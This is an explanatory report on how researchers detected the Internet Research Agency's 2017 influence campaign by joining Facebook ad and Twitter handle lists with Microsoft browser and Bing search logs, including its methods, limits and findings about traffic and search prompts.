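# Detecting AI-enabled influence operations by joining data across platforms: lessons from the 2017 Internet Research Agency measurements

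## The 2017 campaign and the detection problem

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before the internet, but social media let a few hundred people in one building pose as thousands of residents of another country.

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, ran an influence operation against the United States using false American accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and several smaller services, along with its own websites. Researchers know the campaign unusually well because the platforms later gave Congress lists of the accounts and much of what the staff had posted. This makes it a good case for studying how to detect such operations from the traces they leave. Detection has become harder since 2017 because software can now write the posts.

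### The agency

The IRA registered as a Russian company in July 2013 and occupied an office at 55 Savushkina Street from 2014. Its early work was domestic, with staff praising the Russian government online and attacking its opponents. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose Concord companies held Russian government contracts, funded the agency. In a University of Melbourne case study, Saletta, Stearne and Ebbott estimated that it had roughly 400 to 600 staff at any one time. In their view, its status as a private business gave the Russian government plausible deniability.

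Much of what outsiders know about the company's internal workings comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the indictment that a grand jury returned on 16 February 2018. It charges thirteen Russians and three companies on eight counts: one of conspiracy to defraud the United States, one of conspiracy to commit wire and bank fraud, and six of aggravated identity theft. The department's press release of the same day, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, states that the law presumes the defendants innocent and that prosecutors did not allege that their conduct altered the outcome of the 2016 election.

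Prosecutors described a firm organised much like an ordinary business, with a management group and departments for graphics, data analysis, information technology, finance and search-engine optimisation. By April 2014 it also had a unit for American audiences, at times called the "translator project", and by July 2016 that unit employed more than eighty people. These "specialists" worked day and night shifts to suit US time zones and had lists of US holidays to post about. Reviewers checked whether their posts could pass for an American's. Managers gave guidance on how many accounts to run, and on which were main accounts and which existed only to promote them. The IT department rented server space in the United States so that connections from Russia would appear to start there. According to *What Did Russian Trolls Want in 2016?* (Jenkins, 2018), which drew on the Russian outlet RBC, employees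 also received a daily list of opinions to push.

The IRA's invented Americans took opposing political positions. "Secured Borders" campaigned against immigration, and "Blacktivist" against police violence. The IRA also ran both "United Muslims of America" and "Army of Jesus". Its Twitter account @TEN_GOP, which it passed off as the Tennessee Republican Party's, gained more than 100,000 followers. On 12 November 2016, days after the presidential election, the IRA used two of its groups to hold rallies in New York, one for Donald Trump and one against him.

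Someone reading any single account could see none of this, but Twitter could see some of it. *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* (Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, 2018) examined the internet addresses from which IRA staff had created 3,841 Twitter accounts. Eighty-nine of those addresses were each linked to two or more accounts, and accounts on opposite sides of American politics often shared an address.

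The agency's aim is still somewhat disputed. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2018 that it sought discord without favouring a candidate, while the Senate committee concluded that it aimed to help Trump and hurt Hillary Clinton. Jenkins thinks each was partly right, because discord came first but the staff did favour Trump. Her team found no IRA post that supported Clinton. For detection, the share of posts that named either candidate matters more. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, an analysis by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues for the Senate committee, put that share at about 6 percent of tweets, 7 percent of Facebook posts and 18 percent of Instagram posts. Anyone who looked for foreign meddling only in posts about the candidates would have missed most of the campaign.

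### Three routes to one website

Black Matters, one of the IRA's midsize brands, shows how the agency ran a single brand across many platforms. IRA staff presented it as a group of Black activists with an independent news site, blackmattersus.com. The first Facebook page dates from June 2015, and the operators announced the website in February 2016. They added accounts on Instagram, Twitter, Google+ and Tumblr, 95 YouTube videos and a podcast. They also advertised for real American writers. DiResta and colleagues point out that an article by a real person avoids the risk of exposure that comes with an invented author.

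Readers could reach articles on blackmattersus.com through ads. The IRA bought 31 Google ads for the site, and some of its Facebook ads linked there too.

Unpaid posts also directed readers to the website. In August 2016 Facebook suspended the "Black Matters" page, which the operators had used mainly to promote street rallies. A page called "BM" was active by 23 August, and on it they posted more than 1,200 links to the website, whereas the old page had carried almost none. They posted the links in batches, one straight after another, which Howard and colleagues took as a sign that the staff had quotas to fill. Howard and colleagues supposed that the IRA had created a new page, but DiResta's team read the same change as a renaming of the old one, so even data from the platform did not settle the question. BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Ran Wild On Tumblr* records a Tumblr post from a blackmattersus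 account that also directed readers to the site. Real organisations with large followings, including Color of Change, shared the site's articles too, presumably without knowing whose they were.

The remaining route was a search engine. On 17 March 2017, the lock screens of some devices displayed a prompt that opened a Bing search for "women scientists" when clicked. The results included a recent article from blackmattersus.com on Black female computer scientists. A person could reach it without following an IRA account, seeing an IRA ad or typing a political word. Spangher, Ranade and colleagues (2020) found this case and describe it in *Characterizing Search-Engine Traffic to Internet Research Agency Web Properties*. They call such a search a preformulated query, because the user clicks a prompt instead of typing. They did not think the evidence was enough to conclude that the IRA had exploited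 these prompts on purpose. Even so, the harmless article fits an old pattern in which the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, planted stories in local newspapers and passed claims through apparently apolitical bodies so that the claims would look trustworthy by the time others cited them.

The website also outlasted the accounts that had promoted it, because platforms cannot take down a site they do not host. Facebook suspended the first page in 2016 and Twitter suspended @blackmattersus in July 2017, but the site was still online when Howard's team wrote about it.

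### What each company could see

No single company could follow a reader along all of these routes. Facebook had records of the ad and the post, Microsoft had records of the Bing search, and neither Facebook nor Twitter could fully see what people did after leaving for another site. The IRA's own files could not fill these gaps. Prosecutors allege that IRA staff destroyed evidence after Facebook disclosed the Russian ad purchases in September 2017, and they quote one defendant's email to a relative about "covering tracks together with the colleagues".

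The remaining evidence is telemetry, the records that a service or program automatically keeps of what its users do, such as pages visited or results shown. Much of the evidence in this field consists of two kinds of entry, impressions and referrals. An impression is one showing of an item to a user, whether or not the user clicks on it. Bing produced an impression of the IRA's article each time it listed the article in the results for "women scientists". A referral is the page or service from which a user arrived at another page, so for someone who clicked on that result, the referral was Bing.

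Telemetry from one company becomes far more useful with record joining, which means matching its entries with those in other datasets that concern the same link, account or event. Spangher and colleagues took public lists of the IRA's Facebook ads and Twitter accounts and looked for the same web addresses and account names in logs from Microsoft's browsers and from Bing. Email addresses can work equally well for matching records. DiResta and colleagues noticed that an email address behind the IRA's "Don't Shoot" YouTube channel also seemed to lead to a Tumblr post urging Pokémon Go players to name their Pokémon after victims of police brutality.

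Evidence combining is a separate step that merges several weak signals into one judgement on whether an account or site belongs to an operation. For example, many of the Twitter accounts that the IRA disguised as American local news outlets posted links dozens of times a day in nearly identical fashion. They posted from internet addresses outside the United States, and their records named a Russian mobile carrier. A scheduling tool could explain the posting pattern, a reporter abroad could explain the foreign addresses, and an immigrant's old phone could explain the carrier. An innocent explanation for all three is much harder to find when the account claims to be a newsroom in an American city. This is still a judgement about likelihood, whereas a join only establishes that two records concern the same thing, so an investigator can join records correctly and still misjudge who is behind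 them.

The joined study, the best known of its kind, covers 1 January to 1 August 2017, so its logs begin almost eight weeks after the election of 8 November 2016. It therefore cannot show how many voters encountered IRA material before they voted, or whether that material changed anyone's mind. The paper lists traffic before and during the election among the things that could not be observed.

The agency was, however, active during this period. Howard and colleagues calculated that the IRA averaged 2,442 Facebook posts a month in 2016 and 4,234 in 2017. Its monthly average on Instagram rose from 2,611 to 5,956, and the volume of its Facebook ads peaked in April 2017. Those seven months are a reasonable sample of the IRA's activity for the narrower question of how such an operation reaches readers.

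### When every account has its own words

The IRA was much easier to investigate because its staff copied material. They took memes from elsewhere and added their own page's logo, sometimes with an identical caption on several pages. They posted the same image of Jesus on the Army of Jesus Instagram account in March and June 2016, and it drew more than 84,000 likes each time. The copying seems to have continued. In October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that had some links to the IRA and posed as Americans on both sides of divisive issues. In *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*, François, Nimmo and Eib (2019) named the operation after the internet slang for copied and pasted text.

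Copied content never reliably distinguished false accounts from sincere ones. A large share of the IRA's images were popular memes that real Americans had made or shared, so both kinds of account could carry exactly the same post. But investigators could at least follow a repeated caption from one suspicious page to the next.

The staff had to vary their messages by hand. DiResta's team describes how several IRA pages told a true story about a Black child who had invented a device, each in its own tone. On one page, the operators complained that the media hid such children from view. On another, they contrasted the boy's life-saving invention with white people's weapons. The staff of blackmattersus.com wrote an article about him, and another IRA brand made a video. Somebody had to compose each version in a second language, and a reviewer might then check that it sounded American. This manual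 work required the night shifts and the daily lists of opinions.

A language model, an AI system that produces text from a written request, removes most of that work. One request could produce fifty versions of the inventor's story, each in the voice of a different imaginary person and in whatever language the audience reads. A program that looks for matching text would find little or nothing, because no two accounts would need to share a sentence. AI companies have already reported influence operations among their own users.

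Much of the operation stays the same even when the posts are worded differently. Someone still has to open the fifty accounts from some device and internet address. The posts still go out at particular times, and if they are meant to bring readers to a website, they still have to lead there. Each of these facts may leave a record that does not depend on the wording of the posts. But different companies hold the records, and each fact alone has many innocent explanations.

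The detection problem is therefore to find the few accounts and sites that belong to one hidden operation among a very large number of mostly genuine ones, without relying on repeated text or knowing in advance whom to suspect. Spangher and colleagues did not have to solve this problem because they started from lists of IRA ads and accounts that Facebook and Twitter had already identified.

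## How the 2017 study joined social, search and browser data

Those lists came from Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, who in 2018 published the IRA's Facebook ads and the names of its Twitter accounts. Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, matched both with Microsoft's browser and search records. Each is a seed list, meaning a list of accounts, ads or sites that someone has already attributed to an operation and that an investigation uses as its starting point.

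*Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US*, a 2018 preprint by Spangher, Ranade and colleagues, covers ads, tweets, searches and possible effects on users. The team's 2020 conference paper on the same work deals mainly with search. Its method is nearly the same, but several of the counts differ.

### The lists from Congress

Each Facebook ad came as a PDF file. According to *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018), each file held the ad's image and text, its dates, its cost in rubles, the audience the buyer had chosen, its total impressions and clicks, and its landing page, the address a click led to. The landing page mattered most to the Microsoft team. They ran text recognition on 3,571 files and used a template to extract the fields, which gave them 3,296 usable ads. Of the other 275 files, 30 were blank or had redactions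 to protect real Facebook users whom the IRA had promoted without their knowledge. The team checked the remaining 245 by hand and concluded that they had lost very few landing pages, because the IRA often bought several ads for the same one.

Published counts of the ads vary. *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, gives 3,393, or 3,519 with the ads that Facebook identified later. The preprint lists 3,393 ads, 3,061 of them usable, in its main text, but 3,519 files in an appendix. Ribeiro and colleagues and *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (2020) both give 3,517, and *Senator, We Sell Ads* (Dutt, Deb and Ferrara, 2018) gives 3,516. Spangher's team did not explain why their final count is the highest. The difference hardly matters for their purposes because the usable ads led to only 350 distinct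 addresses, an average of more than nine ads per address, so a missing ad seldom meant a missing address.

The list's omissions matter more. Facebook had attributed 470 pages to the IRA, but the preprint reports ads for only 104 of them, and Facebook's researchers put the true number at 107. The committee released the ads without the about 80,000 unpaid posts from IRA pages. The study therefore excluded visits to any page the IRA never paid to promote. The list also included ads that probably never ran, since Dutt and colleagues found at least one impression for only 2,600 of the 3,516 ads they examined.

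The Twitter list consisted of handles, the account names that follow the @ sign. Twitter gave Congress 2,752 handles in 2017, then later added 1,103 and withdrew 14, for a total of 3,841. The list contained no tweets, and Twitter had removed the accounts' tweets from public view when it suspended them. Two professors at Clemson University could still retrieve them because the university had access to Social Studio, a marketing program that archives tweets soon after people post them. The data in FiveThirtyEight's *Why We're Sharing 3 Million Russian Troll Tweets* are 2,973,371 tweets from this archive, posted by 2,848 handles.

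Linvill and Warren had also read the accounts and sorted them. Their paper *Troll Factories* (2018) distinguished "right trolls", "left trolls", "news feeds" that posed as local news outlets, "hashtag gamers" who joined in Twitter word games, and "fearmongers" who spread an invented story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys. Spangher's team kept English tweets from the left, right and news accounts, about 1,746,000 in all, then narrowed these to the 471,000 posted from 1 January to 1 August 2017. Those came from 320 handles (360 in an appendix to the preprint). Leaving out the fearmongers and hashtag gamers probably lost little data, because the turkey story dates from November 2015 and Linvill and Warren found that the hashtag gamers had almost stopped tweeting by the summer of 2017.

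### Microsoft's logs

The browser log covers 212 days of page visits in the desktop versions of Internet Explorer 11 and Edge. Each entry has a time and a web address but no name, and the data include users' approximate locations. According to the paper, users had given permission. Microsoft's *Data collection summary for Windows* (2019) lists browsing history among the data that users can choose to send. Several of the same researchers had already used logs from these two browsers to measure visits to fake-news sites before the 2016 election (Fourney, Racz and colleagues, *Geographic and Temporal Trends in Fake News Consumption*).

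To see how a person moved from one page to the next, the team grouped visits into sessions, in which consecutive visits were less than 30 minutes apart.

The second log came from Bing and covers the same 212 days. It holds the addresses Bing displayed in its results as well as the ones people clicked. The researchers could count impressions of IRA material only in this log.

### Matching the records

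To join two datasets, an analyst needs a join key, which is an item that appears in both. The 2017 study used web addresses, or account names within those addresses, as keys. It never used a person's identity, and the public lists contained nothing about readers that could have been used to match them.

Matching records by web address is difficult because one page can have several addresses. Facebook sometimes inserts "/pg/" into a page's address, so an exact comparison would treat facebook.com/pg/blacktivists and facebook.com/blacktivists as different pages. Spangher's team at Microsoft removed such additions before comparing addresses. Differences in how the teams cleaned addresses may partly explain why Ribeiro and colleagues counted 462 landing pages in the same release, while Spangher's team counted 350.

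Twitter replaces links in tweets with shortened addresses that do not show the destination. To find the destinations, the researchers searched the old browser logs for clicks on these addresses and noted which page each click led to. This worked long after the tweets were gone, but only for links that at least one user of a Microsoft browser had followed.

Most of the pages the tweets linked to were useless as keys for joining the data. More than 95 percent of the tweets were retweets, and many linked to well-known sites such as nytimes.com. A visit to a New York Times article is not evidence of contact with the IRA, even if an IRA account had linked to it. The team therefore looked for visits to the tweets and profiles themselves, searching the browser log for addresses that contained both "twitter.com" and a listed handle. For the Facebook ads, the team could use the linked pages because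 the IRA controlled almost all of them. The team counted a visit when someone went from facebook.com to one of those pages.

Searching for a handle inside a longer address can produce false matches. Linvill and Warren had a similar problem when they collected tweets. Their search for the IRA's @Brooooke also returned @_Brooooke_ and nine other variations, and they had to remove 17,980 tweets by accounts that were not the IRA's. Spangher's team mention no similar clean-up of the browser matches. Any false matches probably had little effect, since most of the clicks the team found went to a few accounts with distinctive names, such as @TEN_GOP.

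For Bing, the researchers compared the addresses in search results with the advertised pages, the IRA's own domains and the addresses of IRA tweets, which Bing sometimes shows in its results. To count searches for IRA accounts by name, they accepted near matches, because few people type a handle exactly. They measured how close a match was with Jaro similarity, which is the average of three shares: the share of the first text's characters that have a counterpart in the second, the share of the second's that have one in the first, and the share of those matched characters that are in the same order. For example, 11 of the 12 characters in "pamela moore" have a counterpart among the 14 in the handle pamela_moore13, all in order, so the score is (11/12 + 11/14 + 1) / 3, or about 0.90, which is above the team's threshold of 0.87. They then reviewed the matches and set aside ambiguous ones such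 as "Tenn GOP", which someone interested in the real Tennessee Republican Party might also type.

According to the preprint, the researchers also used web addresses to recover some of the unpaid posts that Congress had not released. Every photo and video on Facebook has its own number, which appears in its address. The researchers collected these numbers from visits to IRA groups and identified 14,860 photo and video posts. They used the time of the earliest click on each post to estimate when the IRA had posted it. This method missed any post that no one in the log had clicked on.

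Spangher's team used only record joining, because the seed lists made evidence combining unnecessary. Telemetry fusion is broader and applies both methods to data from several services.

### One visit, step by step

Suppose someone spends part of an evening in March 2017 browsing in Edge on a desktop computer. This session is invented, but the IRA page, handle and article in it are real.

| Time | Page in the browser log | Arrived from | Result of the matching |
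|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | facebook.com/pg/blackmattersus.mvmnt | Facebook | Matches an advertised page once "/pg/" is gone |
| 19:10 | A tweet by @Crystal1Johnson | Twitter | Matches a listed handle |
| 19:35 | Bing results for "women scientists" | Lock-screen prompt | No match in the browser log |
| 19:36 | Article on Black female computer scientists, blackmattersus.com | Bing | Matches an IRA domain |
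| 20:20 | A New York Times article | Twitter | No match |

The first four visits form one session, because the longest gap between them is 25 minutes. The newspaper article comes 44 minutes after the previous visit, so it begins a new session. An IRA account might well have retweeted the article, but the researchers would not have counted it.

The search at 19:35 also appears in Bing's log, along with the addresses on the results page. One is the blackmattersus.com article, so the team can record an impression and then a click a minute later. The article's address is enough to make both matches, so the team does not need to know that the Bing log and the browser log show the same person. Someone else who saw the same results and clicked on a page about Marie Curie would add an impression of the IRA article to the Bing log, but nothing in the browser log would match the seed lists.

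The browser log also allowed the team to look for people who had seen IRA content on both Facebook and Twitter. Neither platform had a record of visits to IRA content on the other, but the browser log included both.

The 19:02 visitor may have clicked an ad, since they came from Facebook to a page that the IRA had advertised. But the log would look the same if they had followed the page months earlier and clicked on a notification, or had seen a friend share one of its posts. The researchers could not tell these cases apart because the log records only page addresses, and Facebook displays its ads with code that runs inside the page.

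Even if a visit were known to come from an ad click, it could be impossible to tell which ad the person had clicked, because many ads could lead to the same page. Ribeiro and colleagues found 259 ads that led to one Black Matters page on Facebook. The click totals in the PDF files can't resolve this, because they cover each ad's whole life and don't show who clicked or when. The impression totals are also ambiguous. Dutt and colleagues took them as the number of times Facebook had shown an ad, while Ribeiro and colleagues took them as the number of users who had spent some time looking at it. The Microsoft team's figures for Facebook are therefore best read as visits from Facebook to pages the IRA had promoted, an unknown share of which came from ad clicks.

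### Labelling politics and emotion

The joined records showed which IRA items people had clicked on, but not what kind of items they were. The team therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label all 1,032 ads that ran after 1 January 2017, 500 randomly chosen tweets, the 500 most-clicked tweets, and the 100 pages with the most impressions on Bing, which accounted for 63 percent of search impressions. For each item, the workers chose one of seven political labels (extreme left, left, center, right, extreme right, apolitical or local news) and one of five levels of emotional intensity.

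Five workers judged each item, and the researchers discarded the answers of workers who disagreed with the others unusually often. They divided each item's clicks in proportion to the votes rather than assigning them all to the majority label. If a page had 1,000 clicks, and two workers called it extreme right, two extreme left and one left, then 400 clicks counted as extreme right, 400 as extreme left and 200 as left. The researchers later merged the extreme labels with the milder ones, so this page would have contributed 600 clicks to the left and 400 to the right.

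This method distinguishes a three-to-two split from a unanimous verdict, which a majority vote would not. But it also treats disagreement about an item as if the item itself were mixed, even though nobody in the example thought the page was partly left-wing and partly right-wing. The results are more trustworthy as totals over many items than as descriptions of any one item.

Two other choices affect how reliable the labels are. Workers saw an item's text but not its image, although much of the IRA's material consisted of images with a few words on them. Dutt and colleagues similarly thought it impossible to tell from the words alone that an ad reading "The blue gang is free to do whatever they want" was about police brutality. The final analysis also counts "local news" as apolitical, although the instructions to workers had defined local news to include local political issues. Some of the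 clicks on "apolitical" content may therefore have gone to stories about, say, a city's police department.

The researchers picked the search pages and half of the tweets for their popularity, so they warned against reading the labels as a profile of everything the IRA wrote. For tweets and search results, the labels come closer to describing what people came across.

### What the logs could not record

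The largest gap is exposure inside Facebook and Twitter. A person could read @TEN_GOP's tweets every morning without clicking on any, and the browser log would contain only a visit to twitter.com. As BuzzFeed News' *New Data Reveals How Some Of Russia’s Online Trolls Went Viral* explains, likes and simple retweets did not register as clicks either. The retweet counts Twitter published for the accounts in October 2018 fill in part of this gap, but they don't show how many people saw a tweet. According to the preprint, the logs could also miss donations that Facebook handled within its own pages. The click data therefore covers only people who responded to IRA material in one particular way, and the number who saw it must have been larger.

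The browser log also excludes phones and tablets. Bing's log includes them, so someone who found the IRA's article on a phone could appear in the search data but not in the browser data. The browser log shows visits that came from other search engines, such as Google, but the team had no record of what those engines displayed to people who did not click. The team also had no access to private messages, which prosecutors say IRA staff used to recruit Americans for rallies.

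Anonymisation protected the people in the logs, but it also kept the team from following anyone over the long term. If a person read the article on computer scientists in March and joined an IRA group in June, the researchers could not connect the two events. Their evidence on how people behaved after seeing IRA content therefore comes from single browsing sessions.

The researchers did not claim that users of Internet Explorer and Edge represent Americans in general, or even other internet users. They reported hundreds of thousands of users and millions of clicks on IRA content, but gave no exact totals, and their charts of search impressions show each day's count as a percentage of the highest day's. Outsiders can rebuild the lists of ads and tweets from public files, but they cannot repeat the joins without Microsoft's logs.

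The team tried to have the companies check its work, and Facebook representatives verified the results. With Twitter, the team could not determine what some of the official figures referred to, such as how "Russian-linked bot accounts" differed from accounts "affiliated" with the IRA. No one outside the companies could check whether the lists were complete. Dutt and colleagues point out that Facebook itself supplied the ad data, and they treat the ads bought in rubles as a minimum for what the wider operation purchased.

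## What the joined data showed about the campaign

Spangher and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on an average day in the first seven months of 2017, about one in 40,000 people in Microsoft's browser log clicked on an IRA page or tweet, and about one in 80,000 clicked on more than one. In one passage of their 2018 preprint, they wrote instead that one in 40,000 people was "exposed to IRA ads", but the log did not record ad views, so the figure must refer to clicks.

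The daily rate does not show how many different people clicked over the whole period. If the same people clicked every day, the share over the whole period would still be one in 40,000. If nobody clicked on more than one day, it would be 212 times as high, or about one in 190.

### Clicks on both campaigns

Hardly anyone clicked on the IRA's Facebook content and its Twitter content on the same day. Spangher and colleagues put the share at 0.02 percent but gave two denominators. In their introduction, it is a share of the users exposed to IRA content, meaning those who clicked on some of it. In their results, it is a share of all users in the data.

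If the 0.02 percent who clicked on both campaigns is a daily figure, it must be a share of the users exposed to IRA content. One in 40,000 is 0.0025 percent of all users, and 0.02 percent of all users would be eight times as many. Everyone who clicked on both campaigns had clicked on IRA content, so they cannot outnumber the people who clicked on any of it. As a share of exposed users, 0.02 percent comes to one in 200 million users on a given day. The figure could be a share of all users only if the team had added up everyone who clicked on both campaigns on any of the 212 days, but they reported it alongside daily averages.

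The researchers found only four web addresses that both the Facebook ads and the tweets promoted, all on blackmattersus.com and none with much traffic. They suggested that the two platforms had different audiences, or that the IRA did little to promote one campaign through the other.

The IRA did more cross-promotion than those four links suggest. Howard and colleagues found that IRA staff regularly used the @blackmattersus Twitter account to post articles from the website and promote events from the Black Matters Facebook page. The Microsoft team compared tweets with paid ads, so it would not have counted an article that the IRA promoted in a tweet and an unpaid Facebook post. The names also obviously connected the two campaigns, since the IRA had a "BlackMattersUS" group on Facebook and a "blackmattersussoldier" account on Twitter. An investigator who looked only for identical links could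 easily have mistaken the campaigns for separate operations.

### Where the traffic came from

Tweets and Twitter profiles received 2.03 times as many clicks as the pages in the Facebook ads, from 1.32 times as many users, or about one and a half times as many clicks per user.

Social media sites supplied 80.7 percent of all traffic to IRA content, and search engines supplied 11.0 percent. Search supplied 23.49 percent of clicks on the pages in the Facebook ads but only 5.38 percent of clicks on tweets. The overall search figure is closer to the one for tweets because tweets attracted about two-thirds of the clicks.

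Bing sent more visitors to the advertised pages than Google did. Google handles most searches in the United States, so this probably reflects who uses Microsoft's browsers. The share of traffic from search could also differ in Chrome or Safari.

Many people reached the tweets from Reddit, the largest source after Twitter itself. Some came from news sites. BuzzFeed News describes an MSN article that quoted and linked to a tweet by the IRA's @SouthLoneStar. The article, about the March 2017 attack outside the British parliament, reported claims that a Muslim woman had walked past the victims while looking at her phone.

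Most of the clicks in each campaign went to a handful of pages or accounts:

| Facebook page | Share of Facebook campaign's clicks | Twitter account | Share of Twitter campaign's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| blacktivists | 20.8% | @TEN_GOP | 46.2% |
| godblessthesouth | 19.9% | @Pamela_Moore13 | 24.5% |
| blackmattersus.mvmnt | 16.9% | @Crystal1Johnson | 7.6% |
| brownunitedfront | 11.6% | @SouthLoneStar | 4.8% |
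| patriototus | 7.7% | @Jenn_Abrams | 4.5% |
| **Top five together** | **77%** | **Top five together** | **88%** |

Other measures show the same concentration. Howard and colleagues calculated that the 20 most-liked of 81 Facebook pages received 99 percent of all engagement. On Twitter, BuzzFeed News found that 79 retweets were enough to put an IRA tweet in the top 1 percent, while @TEN_GOP's tweets averaged 571. It therefore matters a great deal which accounts an investigator finds. Someone who found all 320 Twitter accounts in the Microsoft study except @TEN_GOP would have missed almost half of the clicks.

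The pages in the Facebook ads drew clicks from 176 countries, but 87 percent of the traffic was American. Spangher and colleagues also compared traffic with census data. Pages about Black Lives Matter had more visitors in states where a larger share of residents were Black (a correlation of 0.88), which suggests that this material reached roughly the audience the IRA wanted.

The data show less clearly how much of the traffic the ads produced. During the seven months, the IRA spent about $15,000 on left-leaning ads and $9,100 on right-leaning ones. To estimate what would have happened without the ads, the team trained a statistical model for each of six busy Facebook groups, using only days when the IRA was not advertising the group. Each model used information such as earlier clicks and new photos to predict whether a day's clicks would be above the group's median. The team then tested the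 models on later days, both with and without ads. If the ads made little difference, the predictions should have been about equally good on both kinds of days.

For the Stop All Invaders group, the model scored about the same on days without ads (0.71) as on days with them (0.72), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Blacktivist, it scored 0.97 on days without ads and 0.70 on days with them, so something outside the model, possibly the ads, was affecting the traffic.

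The team inferred that without ads, the left-leaning groups would have had fewer busy days and the right-leaning groups about the same number. BuzzFeed News went further and called the ads crucial to traffic spikes for the IRA's left-wing content. But the evidence for a political difference is weak. The score also dropped for patriototus, a right-leaning page, from 0.88 to 0.70, and six groups are too few to separate the effect of their politics from that of their other differences.

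### What people found through search

Bing displayed 6,384 items from the IRA's websites during the seven months. Preformulated queries, the searches people reach by clicking a prompt, produced 54 percent of the impressions and at least one impression for 2,725 of the items. Spangher and colleagues give that share of items as 45 percent, but 2,725 out of 6,384 is 43 percent.

Excluding the 50 most successful pages lowers the share from 54 percent to 35 percent. Prompts mattered less for IRA tweets, producing 17 percent of their search impressions.

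The largest spike came from the lock-screen prompt for "women scientists". The article on Black female computer scientists accounted for almost 98 percent of the impressions at that peak, and the prompt supplied 99 percent of them. "Malcolm X" and "June 20 birthdays", two prompts in a rewards programme, had a similar effect on other days. The researchers also linked three spikes to prompts for "lowes", "craigslist" and "spotify", but those prompts supplied only 8 to 16 percent of the impressions.

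These spikes would be poor evidence of manipulation to an investigator who didn't know who owned the site. Microsoft chose which searches to promote, so its decisions could cause a sudden rise in a page's search traffic without any involvement from the page's owner.

After clicking a prompt, people also spread their clicks more evenly across the results than they did after typing a search. In typed searches, they were 4.2 times as likely to click on an IRA page in first place as on one in fifth. People who follow a prompt may be browsing out of curiosity rather than looking for a particular answer.

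Typed searches containing the word "patriotic" produced more than half of the typed-search impressions for right-leaning IRA pages. Almost nobody searched for the IRA's websites or Facebook pages by name. But about 10 percent of the searches that brought up IRA tweets were clearly for an IRA account, such as "pamela moore", so some people evidently knew these invented Americans well enough to look for them.

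Tweets could also appear in search results during breaking news. On 30 June 2017, a doctor named Henry Bello opened fire in a New York hospital. IRA staff posted a tweet from @TEN_GOP about Bello's previous arrests, and Bing showed it to people searching for news of the shooting. The resulting traffic spike was the account's biggest of the period.

Most news articles about the shooting appeared on 1 July, after Bing had indexed the tweet. Spangher and colleagues concluded that the IRA had published before local news outlets could, but their article count is weak evidence for that because it comes from a worldwide database. The outlets with the most stories on 1 July include a Czech newspaper and an Australian one, and New York reporters may still have published first.

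### Neutral pages and filters for inflammatory text

Apolitical, unemotional pages did best in search, while political and emotional ones did best on Facebook. The comparison is most convincing within blackmattersus.com, because the site and its owner are the same for both. In the preprint by Spangher and colleagues, the site's three articles with the most clicks from Facebook are about the arrest of a New Jersey police officer, a "provocative" ballet dance, and a television network replacing Tamron Hall with Megyn Kelly. The three with the most clicks from search are about a Black inventor, the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson, and Black female computer scientists.

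The likely explanation, which the Microsoft team did not test, is that people use the two services differently. Someone who searches for Katherine Johnson probably wants to know who she was and can learn that from a plain article. On Facebook, people see much of what their friends share, which is often something that made them angry or proud. Howard and colleagues found that the IRA's five most-shared and five most-liked Facebook posts were all about divisive issues.

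The pages that Bing displayed after a prompt were more political and more emotional than those it displayed after a typed search. For example, the prompt for the harmless term "craigslist" could lead to an article about race, in which a school suspended a student over a "slaves for trade" ad.

A filter for inflammatory text would have missed much of this campaign. The workers who labelled the tweets rated nearly 43 percent of them emotionally neutral. DiResta and colleagues found that most posts on a given IRA page strengthened the group's sense of belonging, with political posts and attacks on outsiders mixed in.

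The filter would have caught many of the posts that spread furthest on Facebook, but it would also have flagged posts by sincere Americans who felt strongly about guns, immigration or the police. It would have missed the article about computer scientists, because nothing in the article's wording was suspicious and its only link to the IRA was its publisher.

### What people did next

Spangher told BuzzFeed News that the neutral articles were part of an "engagement funnel". He thought the IRA was playing "a long game", attracting people with harmless material in the hope of showing them something more inflammatory later.

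The layout of blackmattersus.com fits this idea, since every article had links for sharing it, joining a mailing list, finding local events and donating money. But few people used them. According to Spangher and colleagues, out of every 10,000 people who had clicked on another page of the site, about 264 clicked a share button, 28 went to the contact page, 11 to an event page and 6 to the donation page. They saw no one continue to PayPal in the same session. They calculated that these rates were about a tenth of the typical rates for online shops, although people reading an article are not much like shoppers.

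The IRA sometimes got more of a response elsewhere. It used Facebook ads to promote a change.org petition asking the US government to list the Ku Klux Klan as a terrorist organisation, and 65,000 people signed it.

The team also compared the news sites that users visited before and after they clicked on IRA content, within a single browsing session and adjusting for the session's length. They found no significant change in how much news people read, how extreme the sites were, or how often people visited the websites of politicians and other major recipients of political donations. States with more clicks on IRA content did not have significantly more protests after the team adjusted for population and general browsing.

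These results are weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. The researchers did not indicate how large a change their tests could have missed, and a slow change of attitude, such as growing hostility to immigrants, might not show up in a single session.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, could follow people for longer. They joined survey answers with Twitter data for 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their account names. The respondents answered questions about politics in April and October 2016 and reported after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts from every account each person followed and looked for tweets by known foreign influence accounts. They called these tweets "exposures", although they could not tell which ones people had read.

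Exposure to Russian accounts was extremely uneven. One percent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. Most respondents received the tweets through retweets by ordinary people rather than by following the Russian accounts themselves.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none from the Russian accounts.

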